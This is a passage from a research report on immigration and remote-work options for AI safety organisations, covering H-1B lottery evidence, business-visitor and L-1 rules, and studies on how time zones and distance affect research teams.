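The figure of 0.4 reflects more than companies' luck in getting visas. Glennon measured lost visas relative to a company's US workforce, so a company that wanted many visas for its size also scored high on this measure, although she controlled for the number of applications. The figure may also be too low, because it leaves out jobs in countries that a company entered for the first time.

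Companies that already operated in at least 15 countries added 0.93 jobs abroad per lost visa, close to full replacement. In countries where companies already had research staff, the extra jobs were all in research and development. Glennon also found growth in other jobs when she included new locations.

The growth was strongest in China, India and Canada. Most H-1B workers come from India and China, so companies could hire similar people there. In Glennon's view, Canada gained because it admits skilled workers more easily than the US does, which let companies employ the same Indian and Chinese engineers in Toronto or Vancouver.

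### What happened to startups that lost

Few startups have a foreign office where they can employ someone who doesn't get a visa. Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner (2021), in *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor*, followed 1,866 startups that entered the visa lotteries of 2007, 2008, 2013 and 2014. More than half the time, a startup had applied for only one visa, so chance decided whether it got everything it had applied for or nothing.

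Over the next three years, 48.9% of the startups that won all their visas raised new outside money, compared with 40.6% of those that won none. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of a startup's visa applications that won in the draw.

| Outcome within three years | Average startup | Effect of a luckier draw |
|---|---|---|
| Raised outside funding | 44.7% | 4.3 points higher |
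| Went public or sold for at least $25 million | 10.3% | 1.4 points higher |
| Went public | 4.3% | 0.9 points higher |
| Patents | 5.4 | 5.8% more |

The results for sales and stock market listings are statistically weaker than the result for funding. Luckier startups also produced more patents but not better ones, judging by how often later patents cited them.

Winning a visa raised the chance of funding about five times as much for startups that offered well above the going rate as for other startups. For the others, it had no clear effect. This suggests that failing to get a visa hurts a startup most when the candidate is hard to replace.

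Small employers can also lose candidates before any visa lottery. *Visa concerns deter foreign-born PhDs from working in startups* (2019) reports a Cornell University finding that foreign-born PhD graduates of American universities applied to startups and received offers at the same rate as US citizens. They were only half as likely to work at one, because they chose large companies with the money and experience to sponsor them.

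### Why a lab and a small nonprofit respond differently

Much of the cost of hiring in another country comes with the first hire there. If Anthropic cannot get a researcher a US visa, it can offer her a job in London, where it already has a payroll, managers and an office. The Berkeley nonprofit would have to set all of this up for one engineer, and a manager's time alone could cost it $30,000.

For research jobs, Anthropic probably falls between the average company in Glennon's study and the most international ones, because most of its overseas offices do no research. The most international companies hired someone abroad for nearly every visa they lost. Google is closer to that group, having hired engineers around the world for decades.

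The nonprofit is more like the startups, since it has one candidate and no foreign office. But large EORs such as Deel and Remote did not exist when the last of those startups entered the draw in 2014. The nonprofit may now be able to use one to employ the engineer in Berlin, for about $7,200 a year in fees, if her permit allows it. A failed visa application should therefore harm it less than it harmed those startups.

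### What employers have done since the six-figure fee

The $100,000 fee of September 2025, which courts have since blocked, is a more recent test. In the first draw after it took effect, registrations fell by 38.5%, from 343,981 to 211,600, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. The fee was probably not the only cause, because the draw began to favour higher-paid candidates at the same time. Bloomberg Government's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* reports that registrations had also been falling for years, from a peak of more than 750,000, but attributes the biggest effect to the fee.

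Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) estimated that 60% of registrations were for workers abroad and therefore subject to the fee, and that employers would pay it for only 30 to 56% of those. On those figures, the fee would remove 27 to 42% of all registrations. The actual fall is within that range, though the comparison is rough because the paper modelled who would be selected, not how many people would register.

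Many employers seem to have hired foreigners who were already in the US, because the fee did not apply to most of them, so the drop in registrations does not show that jobs went abroad. The share of selected candidates with advanced US degrees rose from 57% to 71.5%, though the new draw may also have contributed. Maxine Bayley, an immigration lawyer quoted in *Trump’s $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* (Bodley, 2026), said that none of her clients had paid the fee. They looked instead for people who already held H-1Bs at other companies. Staffing firms that serve large tech companies gave priority to recent graduates and other immigrants in the country, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Cato Institute's *Trump’s Other Tariff*.

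Rajulaw's *Few Employers Paying the New H-1B Overseas Hiring Fee* (2026) reports that, according to a government lawyer in court, only about 70 employers had paid the new H-1B fee for overseas hires by March 2026. That number understates how many were willing to pay, because employers that go through the yearly draw cannot file their petitions until April, and most of them had not yet had to decide.

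Some of the 30 most valuable US startups, however, hired more H-1B employees after the fee than before, which employment experts attribute to the race for AI talent, Bodley reports. Among the big Indian outsourcing companies, H-1B approvals fell from 6,126 to 4,450 at TCS between fiscal years 2025 and 2026 but rose from 2,856 to 4,113 at Infosys, according to *US H-1B fee proposal may slow Indian IT hiring, push work offshore* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

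All of these are observed changes except the Penn Wharton projection, but the evidence that employers will move jobs abroad because of the fee consists mostly of expectations. In a survey by Blind, a workplace app, half of respondents said their companies would expand overseas, and 23% expected more hiring in the US, according to New India Abroad's *Half of U.S. professionals say H-1B fee hike to fuel offshoring*. Blind asked professionals, who may know little about their employers' plans. Nick Catino of Deel told Dhruvaraj that competition for Indian engineers was growing outside the US, but Deel makes money when companies hire abroad.

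Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, says its members have expanded local hiring in the US and now rely less on H-1Bs. That change began about five years ago, before the fee was introduced.

None of these sources counts jobs that companies moved abroad because of the fee. DHS's proposed $103,265 charge could have a stronger effect, because employers subject to the cap could not avoid it by hiring foreign graduates of American universities.

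### The argument that limits help American workers

The US government expects employers that cannot bring in foreign staff to hire and train Americans. The best evidence that they do also comes from visa lotteries. Doran, Gelber and Isen (2020) studied the lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007 and found that H-1B workers crowded out domestic workers and had little effect on patents. If so, a company that loses the lottery may hire an American instead.

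Dimmock and colleagues argue that those draws covered unusual applications. In both years, USCIS gave out most visas in the order petitions arrived and held a lottery only among those that came in on the last day. For 2006, only about 150 visas were assigned by lottery. A company that badly needed someone would have applied earlier, so the study may have covered the hires that were easiest to replace.

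Doran, an economist at Notre Dame, told CBS News that the new fee might greatly raise demand for Americans available to do the same work. Many other economists expected more domestic hiring in some industries but slower growth overall.

Some employers may also be using the H-1B visa to save money. Borjas (2026), in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand*, found that H-1B workers earn 15% less than comparable Americans. He revised the paper after two written critiques and put the gap at 15.5%, according to *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*. At 15%, an employer that pays an H-1B worker $106,000 saves about $18,700 a year, or $112,000 over the six years that the visa can last. A $100,000 fee would cancel most of that six-year saving.

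But this evidence does not show that a fee would create many jobs for Americans. Borjas concludes that many employers would pay the fee and that demand for visas would hardly change. In an earlier version, he expected demand to stay strong even if companies moved some of the jobs abroad.

The two sides may be describing different jobs. An employer that can't get a visa for a worker may well hire locally if many Americans can do the work. That would fit the finding that startups gained little from H-1B workers on ordinary pay. Someone who can build tests for dangerous AI capabilities is harder to replace, so Glennon's results are probably the better guide for AI safety research.

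### How far the findings apply to AI safety

Glennon's study and the one by Dimmock and colleagues both cover companies subject to the cap, and most of their data are more than ten years old. METR could not have appeared in either sample because, as a cap-exempt nonprofit, it does not enter the visa lottery. Cap-exempt employers did owe the $100,000 fee, but it is hard to predict how they would respond to it from how companies responded to losing the lottery.

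The labs are a closer match because they are subject to the cap and want people with rare skills. The $100,000 fee is a small cost for them, less than a third of a year's pay at the bottom of the range Anthropic has advertised in Zurich. Losing the draw or a ban on a researcher's nationality is more likely than the fee to move a job abroad.

The timing also suggests that the fee did not start the labs' expansion. OpenAI opened its London and Tokyo offices and announced the one in Zurich before the end of 2024, well before the fee. The cap was already preventing candidates from getting visas by then, so visas could still have been a motive, alongside customers and local talent. Glennon could separate such motives because she had thousands of companies to compare, but three labs are too few for that. The labs' records of which candidates failed to get a visa, and where those candidates ended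 up working, would be much better evidence.

If the labs respond like the multinationals Glennon studied, they may hire in London as those companies hired in Canada. A lab can employ an Indian or Chinese researcher in London after failing to bring her to San Francisco.

The Berkeley nonprofit has one candidate. If she can't get a visa, it will either employ her in Germany or lose her, and an average of 0.4 jobs abroad per lost visa doesn't predict which.

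## Business visits and later transfers to the main office

If the engineer takes the job in Berlin, she will sometimes need to meet her colleagues in person, and she may still hope to move to Berkeley. She can attend meetings on a visitor visa as long as she doesn't do her ordinary work during the trip. The nonprofit can't use the L-1 visa to move her permanently because it has no related business in another country. The visa requires one, even though it is meant for people who have already worked for the organisation abroad.

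### What a visitor may do in the United States

The B-1 is the US visa for business visitors. According to the State Department's *Tourists and Business Visitors and Mexican Border Crossing Cards* (2026), part of its manual for consular officers, B-1 holders may consult business associates, negotiate contracts and attend conferences or seminars, but may not perform "skilled or unskilled labor". The department concedes that the line can be hard to draw, and bases most of its examples on an old case about a tailor who measured American customers for suits that his firm made abroad. He counted as a business visitor because the main business and the profit stayed outside the US.

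A four-day retreat in Berkeley to plan next year's tests is a lot like the tailor's trip, because the engineer finds out what her colleagues need and then goes home to build it. If she stays two more weeks and writes the same software at a Berkeley desk, she is working in the US without permission.

The rules on training are less clear. Someone employed abroad may come for a formal training programme while her foreign employer keeps paying her, but on-the-job training normally needs a different visa. So the nonprofit could explain its confidential tests to her in a seminar, but should not schedule her to run them.

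An American organisation may reimburse a visitor's reasonable travel and living costs, but may not pay her a salary for work she does in the US. Staff of a lab's London company have little trouble with this rule, because the department does not treat pay from a separate foreign business as coming from an American source. An EOR also pays from a foreign payroll, but the money comes from the nonprofit in Berkeley, and a consular officer might object. Her position is weaker still if the nonprofit pays her directly. The nonprofit should get advice before her first trip, and a contractor should not bill for days she spends in the US.

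If the London employee's work would qualify for an H-1B, a consulate can also issue her a B-1 "in lieu of H", which lets her do that work in the US for a short time while the foreign company pays her. The visa must carry a note saying it was issued in lieu of H, because an ordinary visitor visa doesn't allow this work.

A German colleague could travel without a visa under ESTA, the online authorisation for citizens of certain countries, but the same limits on work apply, according to the State Department's *FACT SHEET*. The engineer needs the visa because she is an Indian citizen. She must show that she has a home abroad she does not intend to give up, and her Berlin lease and job will help. If the officer asks about her plans and the nonprofit has also entered her in the H-1B draw, she should say so. Under a pilot that runs to the end of 2026, some consulates offer an interview within ten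 business days for an extra $750, according to Envoy Global's *What is the B-1 Visa*.

### What a visitor may do in the United Kingdom

British rules on remote work are more relaxed. Since January 2024, visitors have been allowed to do their overseas job remotely while in Britain, as long as this is not the main purpose of the trip. They can usually stay for up to six months, but they still may not fill a role in the British office or take a salary from it.

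| Activity at the hub | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings or a retreat | Allowed | Allowed |
| Formal training for a job abroad | Allowed if a foreign employer keeps paying her | Allowed if she cannot get it at home |
| Doing her usual job from a laptop | No general permission | Allowed if it is not the main purpose |
| Covering for an absent colleague | Not allowed | Not allowed |

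British rules also let an employee of an overseas company advise, train and solve problems for British staff of the same corporate group on a specific internal project. Someone employed by an unrelated EOR may not qualify. The engineer would need a British visitor visa too.

### When a visit turns into ordinary work

A business visit usually turns into regular work through small requests. For example, an engineer has a few days between the end of a retreat and her flight home, and a colleague asks her to help with a test that keeps crashing. Nobody is likely to notice one such afternoon. But if she comes back every other month and continues her regular work during each visit, she is in effect commuting to a job in Berkeley.

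A border officer who reaches that conclusion can refuse her entry and cancel her visa. If the government decides that she lied about the purpose of her trip, it can bar her permanently unless she gets a waiver, and that bar could block a later H-1B or L-1 application. The nonprofit also risks penalties for employing someone who lacks permission to work.

The employer can prevent most of this by giving her an agenda and a letter to carry, stating the dates, the meetings, who pays for what and when she goes home. Her manager should also take her off the task rota for the week. Otherwise the team's project tracker will show work that the letter doesn't mention.

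### Meeting in a third country

Some staff cannot even get a visitor visa, because of a US entry ban or because a consular officer doubts that they will go home. The organiser should then list everyone's citizenships and residence permits and look for a country that all of them can enter.

The Berkeley nonprofit could meet in Berlin, where the engineer already is. American citizens can visit for up to 90 days in any 180-day period without a visa. Lisbon or Amsterdam would also work, because a German residence permit lets her visit other countries in the Schengen area, Europe's zone without routine border checks, for the same length of time.

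The organiser also has to check that everyone can get back. A Berkeley colleague whose H-1B visa has expired may be able to stay in the US lawfully, but if he leaves he will normally need a new visa to return. He could be stuck abroad for weeks, or much longer if his country has since come under an entry ban, so he should join by video. If no country suits everyone, it is better to hold two smaller meetings.

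The host country will have its own rules for business visitors, so the team should hold meetings there rather than set up a temporary office. Staff should travel without credentials for unreleased models, because border officers can search laptops.

### How an L-1 transfer works

An L-1 has no annual cap or lottery, and neither of the six-figure H-1B charges applies to it. Unless otherwise cited, the rules below come from *Intracompany Transferees* (2024), another part of the State Department's consular manual. USCIS does not have to follow that manual.

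The foreign employer must be the same organisation as the American one, or its parent, branch, subsidiary or affiliate. The organisation must also keep doing business in the US and at least one other country for as long as the employee stays on the L-1. "Doing business" means regularly providing goods or services, so an empty office is not enough.

**She must have worked full-time outside the US for one continuous year within the past three years.** USCIS counts the three years back from the day the employer files the petition, not the day she plans to arrive (Proskauer, *USCIS Clarifies the L-1 One-Year Foreign Employment Requirement*, 2018). Short trips to the US do not break the year, but they do not count towards it. In *Matter of B-, Inc* (2018), a decision by USCIS's Administrative Appeals Office, an employee's petition failed because he had spent 142 days in the US over a period of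 more than 15 months, which left only 327 qualifying days.

**Her work must fit one of two L-1 categories.** The L-1A is for managers and executives, who may stay for up to seven years. A manager's main work must be managing people or an essential function. The L-1B is for staff with specialised knowledge, who may stay for up to five years. Time on an H-1B counts towards both limits.

Most researchers would need the L-1B, which requires specialised knowledge and is hard to get on general ability alone. The knowledge must concern the employer's own products, research or methods, and must come from significant experience there. An engineer who built a lab's private testing system has a decent case, and a better one than an engineer who mostly uses an open-source tool such as Inspect, which people elsewhere can learn. An L-1B holder also cannot work mainly at another organisation's site under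 that organisation's control, so a nonprofit could not use the visa to place a researcher permanently inside a lab.

The employer files a petition, and the researcher applies for the visa. The first approval lasts up to three years, or one year if the American office is new. A large company can get a blanket approval for its whole group and send employees straight to a consulate. To qualify, it must, among other things, have at least three branches, subsidiaries or affiliates and meet one size test, such as having 1,000 US staff. The government designed the blanket rules to exclude small employers and nonprofits, which have to petition for each person.

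In spring 2026, the petition cost a nonprofit $1,195 and a larger company $2,485, excluding legal and visa fees. For another $2,965, USCIS promised a response within 15 business days. The law gives USCIS 30 days to decide a complete petition, but ordinary cases often take months, so an employer with a start date in mind should budget for the faster service. Refusal rates have varied widely over the years, and L-1B petitions are generally riskier than L-1A ones. USCIS publishes refusal figures for both types, which the employer's lawyer should check before anyone resigns or ends a lease.

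A year at a lab's London office fits these rules well, though she still has to fit a category. The British and American companies belong to the same group, the lab will keep doing business in Britain after she leaves, and her payslips show who employed her. The labs have given talent and customers, not later transfers, as their reasons for having overseas offices, so she should ask the recruiter how many people from that office have moved to San Francisco, and on which visa.

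### Whether a year with an EOR counts

The engineer's best precedent is the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Chartier* (1977). Chartier worked from his home in Canada for a Michigan company that had no Canadian office or subsidiary. The immigration service tried to deport him, arguing that he had never qualified for his L-1. The board sided with Chartier and saw no reason to treat companies with subsidiaries abroad differently from companies that employ staff abroad directly.

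This seems very similar to the Berlin example, but Chartier's employer had an affiliate in Belgium. The Administrative Appeals Office's *In Re* (2022) shows why having an affiliate matters. A telecommunications company wanted to transfer a manager it employed directly in Mexico, where it had no separate entity. The office allowed the transfer because the company had related businesses in about 15 other countries. An employer needs at least one related business abroad, but not necessarily in the country where the employee works.

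The Berkeley nonprofit has no branch or related company abroad, so a year in Berlin will not qualify the engineer for an L-1, whether she works through an EOR or on the nonprofit's own payroll. If the nonprofit later opened an active British company, it could argue that her time in Berlin counted. A lawyer would have to advise whether the months before the British company existed also counted.

A lab with a London office that employs someone in Berlin through an EOR has a better argument, but must still show that it was her real employer. In the Justice Department's *Matter of Pozzoli* (1974), an immigration official ruled that the source of an IBM manager's pay did not matter. But IBM's own Italian subsidiary paid that manager, whereas an EOR is unrelated to its client. Berardi Immigration Law's *The “Typical” L-1 Case* reports that the immigration service once accepted pay through an unrelated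 payroll company if the American employer could prove control over the employee.

Because a German EOR is the legal employer, an officer could still reasonably conclude that she spent the year working for the EOR. The argument is worth making if she is already employed through one, but a lab that plans a transfer from the start should put her on the payroll of its own foreign company.

### Whether a year as a contractor counts

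Here too, employment status depends on more than the contract's label. In *Matter of B-USAS-, Inc* (2016), the Administrative Appeals Office found that an insurance executive was an employee even though he had worked under a "service agreement", received no employee benefits and reported his own income for tax. The office reached this finding because the company gave him an assistant, an office and equipment, reviewed his performance each year and paid him monthly.

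The Administrative Appeals Office's *Matter of M-US, Inc* (2016) concerned a software manager in Poland who invoiced through his own one-man business. Under his contract, he worked without the company's direction and supervision, but the company told USCIS in a letter that it controlled everything he did. He had also described himself as self-employed on an earlier visa form. The office sent the case back for a new decision under the right test, without approving the transfer. In a third case, the Administrative Appeals Office (2007) rejected a self-employed construction supervisor whom a firm paid by the project. He could document only four months of pay over two years.

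A contractor can qualify for an L-1 only by proving that she was really an employee, so a genuinely independent contractor can't qualify. That proof is dangerous in Germany, because a letter to USCIS stating that the nonprofit set her tasks, supplied her laptop and reviewed her work would also give the German pension insurer strong evidence that she was misclassified.

### Two timelines for the engineer

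The table compares two jobs, one with the nonprofit through an EOR and one at a lab's London company. It assumes that the nonprofit is subject to the H-1B cap and allows for ten days of visits to the US during her year in London.

| Date | EOR job in Berlin | Job at a lab in London |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Starts work on 1 March; enters the H-1B draw | Receives her British visa |
| April 2027 | In Berlin | Starts work in mid-April |
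| October 2027 | Moves to Berkeley if the draw selected her | In London |
| March 2028 | Completes a year but cannot use an L-1; enters the second draw | In London |
| Late April 2028 | In Berlin | Completes her qualifying year; the lab can file |
| Summer 2028 | Leasing limit ends the placement on 31 August | Moves to San Francisco if she gets the L-1 |
| October 2028 | Moves to Berkeley if the second draw selected her | In San Francisco |

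The London route is slower than winning the first draw and slightly faster than winning the second. It depends much less on luck, though the lab still has to persuade USCIS that her knowledge is specialised. The lab could also enter her in the draw each March, which would give her a second way to move.

The nonprofit cannot easily copy this by setting up a British company for her. If she were its only employee, the company would probably stop doing business when she left for Berkeley, and her L-1 depends on the organisation staying active abroad. The company would need at least one other person in London with real work to do who intended to stay. If the nonprofit is cap-exempt, it should petition for an H-1B instead, which does not require a year abroad.

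### What to keep from the first day

An employer that might want to transfer a researcher later should save her employment contract, every payslip, organisation charts, performance reviews and a description of what she built that nobody outside the company could have. In the insurance case, a staff directory, a company email address and a business card helped. If she is hired through an EOR, the service agreement and records of who set her tasks matter most.

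The researcher should keep a list of every day she spends in the US, along with her boarding passes. She should also describe her employment the same way on every visa form, even one for a three-day retreat, because an officer may compare the forms years later.

Many of the same records would help with an O-1, the US visa for people with extraordinary ability. It has no cap and requires neither a year abroad nor a related foreign entity, so work through an EOR or as a contractor can count fully. An American employer or agent has to file the petition. A researcher who hasn't won a major international prize normally has to meet at least three of eight criteria, which include judging other people's work, publishing scholarly articles, making original contributions of major significance, playing an essential role at a distinguished organisation and earning a high salary for the field.

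She can work on most of these from Berlin, for example by reviewing papers for conferences and putting her name on published evaluations. USCIS compares a salary with others in the same country, so €130,000 may look more impressive in Germany than $150,000 would in Berkeley. Her confidential work is harder to use, because an officer cannot judge tests that no one is allowed to describe. The nonprofit could help by releasing some of her software under her name and by asking partner labs early on whether they would write letters about the confidential work.

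## How distance affects research teams

Visits and retreats bring a team together for a few weeks a year at most. The rest of the time, the engineer in Berlin and her colleagues in Berkeley would work apart, and they would notice the time difference first.

### Working hours shared with Berkeley

If everyone works from nine to five, working hours in Berkeley and London never overlap, because 9:00 in Berkeley is 17:00 in London. For a two-hour overlap, the Londoner has to work until 19:00. The table gives the same calculation for five cities. It assumes that the Berkeley team keeps its normal hours and that the person abroad works during either the first two or the last two of them, whichever lets her sleep more.

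| City | Hours ahead of Berkeley, winter | Hours ahead, summer | Two shared hours, winter (local time) | Two shared hours, summer (local time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 8 | 8 | 17:00–19:00 | 17:00–19:00 |
| Zurich | 9 | 9 | 18:00–20:00 | 18:00–20:00 |
| Bengaluru | 13½ | 12½ | 22:30–00:30 | 21:30–23:30 |
| Singapore | 16 | 15 | 07:00–09:00 | 06:00–08:00 |
| Tokyo | 17 | 16 | 08:00–10:00 | 07:00–09:00 |

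Berlin keeps the same time as Zurich. Tokyo has the largest time difference from Berkeley but some of the easiest meeting hours, including one shared working hour in winter. Tokyo's morning is Berkeley's previous afternoon, so Friday afternoon in Berkeley is already Saturday in Tokyo, and the two teams can meet on only four days a week. Bengaluru is the hardest to schedule with, because even if the Berkeley team starts early, a 7:00 call there is at 20:30 in Bengaluru in winter.

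The hub's location matters as much as the researcher's. Nine-to-five workdays in London and Bengaluru overlap by two and a half hours in winter and three and a half in summer, so Google DeepMind's researchers in Bengaluru can talk to colleagues at its London headquarters during their normal afternoon.

The US and Europe change their clocks on different dates, so for about three weeks a year Berlin is only eight hours ahead of Berkeley. In 2027 those weeks run from 14 to 28 March and from 31 October to 7 November. The winter figures could also change permanently. In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would keep daylight saving time all year but let states opt out (CBS News, *House passes bill to make daylight saving time permanent*). If the bill became law and California did not opt out, London would gain one shared hour with Berkeley in winter and Tokyo would lose its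 only shared hour. The Senate is unlikely to act in 2026, according to PBS News' *Senate is skeptical about making daylight saving time permanent despite Trump's pressure* (2026).

The time difference slows down anything that needs several rounds of discussion. Suppose the engineer in Berlin finishes a piece of code at 15:00. Her reviewer in Berkeley starts work at 18:00 Berlin time and sends comments an hour later. If she has stopped for the day, she replies the next morning, and he reads her reply that evening. Three rounds of comments take about three days, whereas two people at neighbouring desks could finish them in an afternoon. The gap can also help. If a colleague in Berkeley reports a broken test at 17:00 California time, she can fix it in her morning, before anyone in California wakes up.

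In *Working around the clock*, Chauvin, Choudhury and Fang (2024) measured the effect of one extra hour of time difference, using the communication records of 12,038 employees of a large multinational. They used clock changes as a natural experiment. India, for example, doesn't change its clocks, so when another country does, the time difference between colleagues in the two countries shrinks or grows by an hour while their jobs stay the same. They compared pairs of colleagues whose time difference had changed with pairs whose hadn't.

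When two colleagues moved an hour apart in time, their calls, meetings and chats fell by 11%. They had lost 19% of their shared office hours, according to Franklin in *The hidden cost of working across time zones*, so they made up part of the loss by talking early or late. An earlier draft, *The Effects of Temporal Distance on Intra-Firm Communication* (2021), adds that email did not increase to fill the gap. People in routine jobs talked less, while people in non-routine jobs kept talking as much as before by talking 18% more outside office hours.

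Research is non-routine work, so the engineer would probably take the evening calls, but she may not be able to keep doing so. Women and people in countries with strict limits on working hours moved fewer of their conversations outside office hours. Germany requires eleven hours' rest between working days, so if a call ends at 23:00, she can't start again until 10:00.

The study counts conversations and doesn't measure finished work. It also provides little evidence about pairs with no shared hours. If one hour was 19% of the overlap, the typical pair shared about five working hours, while Berlin and Berkeley share none.

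### Alone at home, in a second office, or in another time zone

Employers call a researcher "remote" if she works alone at home, sits with colleagues in a second office, or works while her team is asleep. These arrangements create different problems, which can combine. The engineer would work alone, with a nine-hour time difference from her team. A new researcher in Anthropic's London office would have nearly the same time difference but would sit with colleagues.

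The strongest evidence in favour of home working comes from people who lived near their office. In *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, Bloom, Han and Liang (2024) report a six-month trial with 1,612 graduate staff at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, and the others came in every day. Of those who could work from home, 4.8% quit, compared with 7.2% of the others. Bloom and colleagues found no difference in performance reviews or promotions over the next two years, or in how much code the programmers wrote.

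Everyone in the trial still spent three days a week in the office with their team, so the results provide almost no evidence about an engineer who never comes in. They are a good argument for letting the Berkeley staff work from home on Fridays.

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) studied software engineers at a large American online retailer, where colleagues have to review each important change to the code. Some teams sat together, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, only the teams that had sat together lost that proximity, so Emanuel and colleagues could separate the effect of sitting together from the other effects of the pandemic.

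Before the closure, engineers whose whole team sat together received 23.9% more comments on their code than engineers on the divided teams. Most of that gap disappeared once everyone worked from home, and Emanuel and colleagues estimate that sitting together increased comments by 18.3%, or about one and a half per piece of code. The ten-minute walk reduced feedback as much as living in different states did.

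The retailer's engineers who worked in the same building also gave each other 14.5% less feedback when even one teammate was elsewhere. If one person had to join a meeting by video, teams usually held the whole meeting online. One engineer told the researchers that a team with a remote member "would almost never book a room". If the nonprofit hires someone in Berlin, her teammates in Berkeley may therefore help each other less.

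Young engineers and new hires lost the most feedback, and women lost more than men. Among women, the loss extended to older engineers who were new hires, as the engineer in Berlin would be. Emanuel and colleagues detected no loss among engineers who were neither young nor new. Experienced engineers wrote more code when they sat apart from their teammates, probably because they spent less time helping them.

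When the retailer later called staff back to the office, engineers whose teammates were all nearby became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than engineers on scattered teams. That is a large change, since such bugs occurred in only 3.5% of their work.

This evidence comes from one company, and the records of feedback end in December 2020, before engineers could ask an AI model to review their code. Apollo Research now looks for people who use AI coding agents every day. An agent gives an engineer working alone another source of comments at any hour, but it may have no record of why the team abandoned an earlier idea.

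People who start a job remotely may also be more likely to leave it. Šmite, Zieris and Damm (2025), in *A Wave of Resignations in the Aftermath of Remote Onboarding*, analysed personnel records from Ericsson in Sweden for 2016 to 2025. People who joined while staff worked from home were significantly more likely to resign within three years than people who had joined before the pandemic, even though they later worked in the office. The researchers had to infer from start dates who had started remotely. Record numbers of people were also changing jobs in several countries at the time, so working from home may explain only part of the difference.

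*The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues, 2021) used the emails, calendars, messages and calls of about 61,000 Microsoft employees in the US to study the company-wide move to remote work in the first half of 2020. Yang and colleagues used the 18% of staff who had worked remotely before the pandemic to filter out its other effects. Remote work cut the share of time that employees spent with colleagues in other groups by about 25%. Employees also made new contacts more slowly, though they built more connections within their own groups.

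Much of the change in contact came from other people's absence, so someone who stayed in the office would still have had less contact with colleagues who had gone home. In *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (2021), Holtz said that in teams that mix office and remote work, having teammates in the office at the same time helps both those who are there and those who are not. The data cover only the first few months of a crisis, and they measure contact, not whether the work got worse.

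A second office should therefore protect close working relationships better than those that depend on chance encounters. Researchers in London can talk to each other throughout the day, but they won't overhear colleagues in San Francisco discussing a failed experiment.

### Do distant teams have fewer new ideas?

Some safety research involves building software to a clear plan, but someone first has to think of a new way to test for a danger. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) examines whether distance makes such ideas rarer. It compares teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents.

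They scored each paper by how far it displaced earlier work. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. The disruption score is then

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite only the older work and 20 cite both, *D* is 0.4. A positive score means more people treated the paper as a fresh start than as an addition to earlier work.

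When all the authors worked in the same city, 28% of papers had a positive score, compared with 22% when they were more than 600 kilometres apart. But distant teams also differ in field, size and experience. After Lin and colleagues adjusted for such differences and compared each author's papers with one another, the figures were 20.4% and 19.5%. The remaining gap is real, given the number of papers, but far too small for a manager to notice in a single team.

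Being in different cities seems to matter more than being in different time zones. Before those adjustments, the share was 28% for teams in the same city, 24% for teams in different cities in the same time zone, and 22% for teams in different time zones.

Lin and colleagues also used authors' statements in 89,575 papers to see who did what. The same scientist helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when working with a team in one city, but in 51% when working with a distant one. This finding is more useful to a research manager than the disruption score, because a manager can change who takes part in planning.

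Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the disruption score drifts as the number of citations grows. That is a bigger problem when comparing work across decades than when comparing teams publishing at the same time. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports that, across 41 million papers, those that drew on more novel combinations of sources tended to have lower disruption scores, so a team with a low score may still be doing original work.

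Newer technology may also have removed the penalty. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) followed teams whose members had worked at one institution and then separated. Over 1961 to 2020 as a whole, separation made a team about 2 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive work, compared with an average likelihood of roughly 10%. In the 2010s, however, the effect faded and then became positive. Chen and colleagues credit video calls and shared documents, and found that being together mattered less where broadband was better.

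Frey worked on both studies, but their findings for recent years differ. Lin and colleagues found that distant teams did worse in every period. One group counts a team as distant if its members are in several cities, the other if they are at several institutions, which may explain some of the difference. In VoxEU's *Disrupting science*, Chen and colleagues suggest that a scattered team can now benefit from each member's local contacts, though they warn against concluding that meeting in person no longer matters. If they are right about local contacts, an engineer in Berlin could bring a Berkeley team ideas it would not otherwise hear.

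The newest large study, *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025), is less favourable to remote work but harder to interpret. It examined 1.6 million preprints and found that after 2020, authors worked with more distant colleagues, and preprints on subjects other than COVID-19 received fewer citations in their first year. Venturini and colleagues suspect that the lack of face-to-face meetings lowered the quality of research. But many other things changed in 2020, and Lin and colleagues had found that papers by distant teams receive more citations on average.

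In an experiment, Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav recruited 1,490 people at five sites of a telecommunications company and put them in random pairs, either in the same room or on a video call, Nature Asia reported. Each pair had to think of new products and then choose one. Pairs in the same room had more ideas and more creative ones. In a laboratory version of the experiment, pairs averaged about 17 ideas in person and 15 by video. Pairs on video were just as good at choosing, and the quality of their final idea did not differ, according to Scientific American.

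Brucks believes that people are most creative when their attention can wander and that screens discourage this, so she suggests turning the camera off while looking for ideas. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that she and Levav had to exclude one group of engineers in Poland who met in a hotel and were distracted by the coffee and cookies. The experiment tested pairs on one short task, and Horvát and Uzzi (2022), in *Virtual collaboration hinders idea generation*, call it a first step.

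This suggests that the nonprofit could use a retreat to think up next year's tests, then choose between them on a video call a week later. Doing both by video would lose only a little, and a good engineer is worth more than two extra ideas per meeting.

### What safety organisations do about distance

Epoch AI is fully remote but holds three staff retreats a year and gives all staff at least 20 days' access a year to its Berkeley office, according to Dynamite Jobs. It accepts applicants from any time zone but prefers people who can travel and who can overlap with both Californian and British working hours, when most of its staff work.

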